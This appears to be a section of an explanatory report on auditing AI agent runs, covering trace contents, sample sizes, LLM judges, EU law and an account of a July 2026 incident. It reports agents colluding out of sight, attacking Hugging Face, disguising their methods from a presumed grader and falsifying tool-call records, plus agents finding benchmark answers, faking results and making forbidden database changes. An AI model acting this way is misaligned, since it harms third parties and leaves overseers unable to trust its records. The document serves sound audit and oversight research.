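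The surest check is to test the account again in the new conditions, for example by moving the agent somewhere unfamiliar, as Frost and colleagues did with their counterfactual trajectories. For LLM agents, the conditions include the software that runs the model. Mahale cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times on settings meant to remove all randomness, and gave 80 different answers. The answers varied because of how the server grouped requests, and special software removed this effect. Changing the graphics processor or software version can also alter the outputs, so even an exact replay is valid only for the setup that produced it.

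### The minimal explanation packet

Chaduvula and colleagues propose a standard format for explanations, the minimal explanation packet, which contains the explanation itself, the evidence and context behind it, and signs of how reliable it is. For an agent that books flights, the explanation is a trace linking its reasoning to its actions. The context includes the customer's request, every tool call and result, and changes to the agent's plan or memory. The signs of reliability are flags for faults, such as losing track of a booking, and checks that the agent behaves consistently when someone replays the run.

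Packaging an explanation with its evidence is clearly better than giving a bare heat map or a stated reason, because a reader can look up what the agent actually received. But the packet covers only the first two of the five requirements, and only for one run. It does not have to identify critical states, describe other branches or state the conditions under which it holds. Replay could supply some of this, but the reported experiments with agents include only flags that an LLM assigned after reading the same log that the explanation summarises, so the flags are not independent evidence.

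They call extremely long runs an open problem and suggest checking them in separate time windows. If the agent misreads a departure time at step 3 and uses it at step 40, this method could miss the error because each window might look sound by itself.

The position paper *Position*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that explanations should cover the whole system, including its tools, its memory and the coordination between its parts. Its framework, ATLIS, has five layers of interpretability and five stages of deployment, with light monitoring at all times and deeper analysis after an incident. Few developers could pay 2,550 times the price of every run for restarts, which supports reserving deeper analysis for incidents. The failures in which other software altered a correct tool call are also a strong reason to look beyond the model. But the framework only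 assigns work to layers, and its explanations will be no better than the methods used in each layer.

### When the account is too long to read

A complete account of a run may be impossible to understand. An agent that chooses among three actions at each step has 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, possible sequences of actions in 50 steps. Describing even the likely ones could take a whole book, so people will rely on summaries, which can mislead in the same way as an explanation of one decision. For example, "The agent usually books the cheapest train" may be true, but readers who rely on it could miss every failure.

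The five requirements are still useful despite this objection, because a summary drawn from a full account has better material than one drawn from a single step. But every summary needs its own prediction test, since a shortened version of an accurate account may not be accurate. One group of readers could receive the summary and another only the agent's success rate. Both would then predict the outcome and route of new runs that the summary's author had not seen. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, someone who always predicts success is right 80% of the time, so the summary helps predict outcomes only if its readers do better than that.

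A summary also has to be more useful than rerunning the agent. A hundred new runs are enough to estimate the success rate to within about 8 percentage points, without any understanding of how the agent works. Where rerunning is possible, an explanation is most useful for predicting the effect of an untried change, such as a new tool or a different corridor, so the test should include such changes.

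## What would an audit of runs require?

Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent may only want to know how often it does something harmful, whatever the reason. An audit tests a claim about the agent's behaviour against a sample of complete runs:

1. State the claim, including what counts as a bad run and which conditions it covers.
2. Choose tasks like those the agent will meet in use.
3. Draw whole runs at random.
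4. Store a complete trace of each run and the state of its environment.
5. Read or score every trace for the behaviour in the claim.
6. Replay suspicious cases to find their cause.
7. Report the rate of bad runs, its uncertainty, and how often the readers make mistakes.

For the train-booking agent, the claim might be that in fewer than 1% of runs it pays for a ticket the customer did not ask for. A reader can check a trace against that claim, but not against "the agent is reliable".

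Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that the claim also determines which reading errors matter most. A search for a rare disaster, such as a coding agent deleting a database, should miss as little as possible, because people can check every alarm by hand. If the audit measures how strongly a habit is linked to success, both misses and false alarms distort the result.

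### Matching the tasks to the use

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) recorded every change that agents made to the database in 2,160 customer-service conversations on a successor to τ-bench. Without added safeguards, agents changed the database when they should have left it alone in 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of retail runs. An audit split evenly between the two would report about 10%, but a company with 90% airline requests should expect about 17.5%.

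The simulated customers in an audit also have to resemble the company's real customers. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall benchmark scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often on these tasks. A company whose customers argue would therefore learn little from the overall score.

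### Counting runs

If an auditor reads 300 independent runs and finds no bad ones, the 95% upper limit on the rate of bad runs is about 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. One bad run among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. At the 1% limit, an agent that makes 10,000 bookings a month could still buy 100 wrong tickets a month. The limit also holds only for the conditions in the sample, so the 300 runs are much weaker evidence after the railway redesigns its website.

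An auditor has to count runs rather than steps because the steps within a run depend on each other. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions at the start of 5% of runs, gets every step in those runs wrong, and makes no other errors. An auditor who reads 30 runs of 500 steps has a 21% chance of seeing none of the failed runs. In that case, all 15,000 steps are correct, and a calculation that treats them as independent puts the error rate below 0.02% per step, although the true rate is 5%.

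Repeated runs of one task also resemble each other. If the 300 clean runs are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the agent always does the same thing on a given task, the auditor has only 30 independent observations and the limit is 9.5%. In Im's 540 runs on 90 tasks without safeguards, the rate of forbidden changes was 11.1%. Treating the runs as independent would give a 95% interval of about 8.5% to 13.8%. Im resampled whole tasks instead and obtained 6.1% to 16.5%, about as wide an interval as 140 independent runs would give.

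### What the trace has to include

A reader needs everything the agent received, including the customer's request and the instructions from the model's provider and the surrounding software. Kirgis and colleagues would also keep the grader's input, rules and decision, since graders make mistakes.

Shortening a trace can reverse a reader's conclusion. Im added a checking model that, before each database change, read a digest containing the first 800 characters of each message in the conversation. In one retail run, the agent tried to change an order, which the rules allowed if the order was still pending. The word "pending" appeared at about character 950 of a tool result, so the checking model rejected a legitimate change five times and the software ended the conversation. About 59% of retail tool results were longer than 800 characters.

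A trace should record the exact model version if the provider discloses it, and the date if it does not, because a model's name is not enough to identify it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that one provider replaced a model with a newer version under the same name. Another service could send successive calls to copies of a model stored at different numerical precision.

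### What reading traces has revealed

Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. They then searched some of the traces with Docent, a tool that uses an LLM to look for behaviour the user describes.

Several kinds of problem did not show up in the scores. In eight cases, agents searching the web found the benchmark's answers. Others wrote plausible results into their code instead of computing them. In airline tasks, agents that charged the wrong credit card or refunded too much scored zero, the same as an agent that had done nothing. The search also revealed that an official example file for τ-bench contained tasks from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with that file and discarded the results.

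Traces can also show that the agent was right and the benchmark wrong. Kirgis and colleagues examined the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench and found faults in 25, such as a reference answer that broke the airline's own policy. Removing those tasks raised the average chance of succeeding five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 agents, which implies an average of 1.6% on the faulty tasks. However, the search began with tasks that agents almost always failed, so it was more likely to find faults that lower scores than faults that raise them. Some of the airline failures that Chaduvula and colleagues tried to explain may also have been faults in the tasks.

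On SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found tool errors in 98% of the runs that solved nothing and in all of the runs that solved at least part of a task. Tool errors were also no more common in failures than in successes in Chaduvula and colleagues' airline runs.

### How well LLMs read traces

Nobody can read thousands of long traces by hand, so most audits will rely on an LLM. The share of traces on which two readers agree can be misleading, because they may often agree by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

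κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

*AgentLTL* (2026) used an LLM and a rule-based check to classify whether an agent's answer was based on what its tools had returned. The two methods agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces. But the LLM classified 6.4% of traces as positive and the check 20.9%, so about 75.4% agreement would be expected by chance, and Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09.

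Other studies report much better agreement. In *ClawTrack* (2026), an LLM scored 50 single turns on four qualities. Its κ with the average of three human experts was 0.85, and the experts' κ with each other was 0.87. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) reports a κ of 0.82 between two LLMs, but two models can make the same mistakes.

Im's results are much worse. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations, and an LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, passed or failed each conversation from its transcript. Im estimates that in 39.9% of all runs the judge would pass a run that people would fail, and that in 1.8% it would fail one that people would pass. People would fail about 43% of all runs, so the judge passed about 92% of those. It gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time.

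The labelled runs included 11 in which the agent made a forbidden change and 55 that were correct in every respect. The table shows how each method did when the LLMs could read the full transcript.

| Method | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the company's policy | 0 | 40 |
| Rule: did a change occur if and only if the task called for one? | 0 | 2 |
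| Comparison with the correct final database | 0 | 9 |

When given the policy document, the stronger judge flagged nearly everything. The simple rule did best in this table, partly because an unexpected change is part of the definition of these 11 cases. Across the whole labelled sample, the rule missed 29 of the 53 runs in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing the database. In most of those 29, the agent made a change with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

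*ClawTrack*'s judge was a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, and scored one turn at a time against detailed criteria, so the two studies do not show which of these differences matters most. Im's two human readers reached a κ of only 0.31 on whether an agent had followed the policy, even after they had met to agree on the criterion. Answering "yes" every time would have matched the final labels on that question more often than any of the automatic methods did. An auditor should test whether people can agree on a claim before asking an LLM to check it.

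The judge's misses also raise the upper limit that a sample can put on the rate of bad runs. Suppose an LLM reads 300 independent runs and flags none. If it catches every bad run, the upper limit is 1%. If it catches 5 in 11, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with forbidden changes, the limit is about 2.2%. If it catches 8%, as GPT-4.1 mini did with incorrect runs, the limit is about 13%. These detection rates are also uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol's is based on only 11 cases and could be anywhere from 17% to 77%.

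Checking only the flagged runs does not solve this. Kapoor and colleagues had people review samples of Docent's flags, and between 87% and 100% were correct, depending on the behaviour. That review did not measure how many runs Docent missed. An auditor could have people read every flagged run plus 300 chosen at random from the rest. If none of those 300 shows the behaviour, then probably fewer than about 1% of the unflagged runs do, however poorly the LLM flags runs.

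### From a flagged run to a cause

Kapoor and colleagues found that agents on SciCode solved at least part of the task in 50% of runs in which they tested their own code, and in 27% of runs in which they did not. This is only an association, since easy tasks may be easier to write tests for. Kapoor and colleagues could not say whether correcting a particular error would have made a run succeed or only exposed the next error, because replaying from each failure was beyond their budget.

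An auditor can save the state of every run and replay only a few, as AISI did with its most serious run. If an agent repeats a harmful action in 20 of 25 replays, that is the rate at one chosen moment in one chosen run, so the report should not combine it with the rate for the random sample.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how outsiders audited the agents' traces.

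Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. They also interviewed OpenAI's researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI had shut down the research model behind about 95% of the agents, so they could not query it either.

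The investigators initially had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check for missing transcripts, they picked messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI then supplied a broader set, which it found with a plain text search for the message board's location. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the likely author of 99. With one miss in 100, we can be 95% confident that the transcripts covered the agents that wrote at least 95% of messages. Any auditor who receives records from a company could use this test if there is a second record to check them against.

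The joint record showed things that no single transcript could. Some agents crashed their own runs, which looks like incompetence in isolation, but the messages showed that other agents had recruited them for risky experiments whose results would help the group. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with one coordinating agent. The messages also preserved some activity that a reset had erased from the transcripts. One agent found messages it had written but did not remember sending.

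Even the joint record was not enough to explain why the agents behaved as they did. They worked hard to disguise how they had obtained their answers because they believed a grader would read their transcripts. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the investigators could learn this only from outside the agents' records.

Sample-size calculations that assume independent runs are also unreliable when agents communicate. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, and their decisions were not independent. If an auditor samples 300 runs from a group that shares a channel, the sample may amount to a single observation, and finding no attack could mean only that no agent had yet suggested one.

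The agents had also falsified parts of the record. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls whose recorded command or output was not the real one. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones. An audit needs a trace stored where the agent cannot edit it, but that is not enough, because the agent may be able to falsify what goes into it.

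The investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. One overlooked a large amount of data when drawing a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. These analyst agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had disguised it as harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation, and METR could not rule out that the model was misleading the investigators. METR believes that human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but could not have covered the material in six days.

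METR does not know why many of the agents stopped at the same moment on July 12. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded what happened after July 13, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and how training had produced the behaviour. Without access to the main model, the team could not replay a run to see what would have stopped it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should trace such behaviour to particular training runs and test the developer's remedies, which could take weeks or months.

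### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires explanations of certain decisions and logs of system events. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system in a listed area, such as recruitment or credit, can ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help identify risks and monitor the systems' operation.

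Article 12 does not yet apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the duties for systems in the listed areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU product law is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

When Article 86 applies is less clear. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Those sections include Article 12 but not Article 86, so the right to an explanation appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so it is uncertain whether anyone can enforce it before December 2027.

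Suppose a recruitment agent exchanges emails with an applicant for three weeks and then recommends rejection. Article 86 would entitle her to an account of the decision to reject her. That account could be accurate without mentioning that the agent misfiled her certificate in the first week. Article 12 should make the mistake easier to find, but it does not require anyone to sample the logs, read them or store enough to replay a run. An agent that only books trains would probably not be high-risk, so neither article would apply to it.

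### Privacy, cost and secrecy

A full trace of a booking contains the traveller's name, plans and payment details. Raza and colleagues note that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, limits how long organisations may keep such data and can require them to delete it. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing identities and giving outside evaluators controlled access. But if software blacks out every card number, an auditor can't see whether the agent charged the wrong card. Replacing each number with its own label, such as "card A", preserves that evidence.

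The text of traces takes little space to store. The leaderboard's runs contain about 2.5 billion tokens, or roughly 10 gigabytes at four bytes per token. Saved copies of databases and virtual machines take far more. Analysing a run's transcript can cost more than the run itself. The leaderboard's runs cost less than $2 each on average, while METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to analyse about 1,300 much longer transcripts, or about $300 each.

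Kirgis and colleagues argue that a tester with a fixed budget learns more from reading a few traces closely than from adding runs. That is a good argument when nobody yet knows what can go wrong. But close reading does not help estimate the failure rate, because ten clean runs leave an upper limit of 26% on that rate however carefully someone reads them.

Companies also have trade secrets in their traces. OpenAI let the investigators read unredacted transcripts on its premises but controlled what they could publish, and allowed them to quote only 30 passages of raw reasoning. METR states that, apart from the redactions it describes, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. An audit is therefore possible despite secrecy, but other researchers cannot check it. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some drafting and redaction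 decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI's terms. The reader argues that if companies do not voluntarily give investigators the access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have, lawmakers should consider requiring it after serious incidents.
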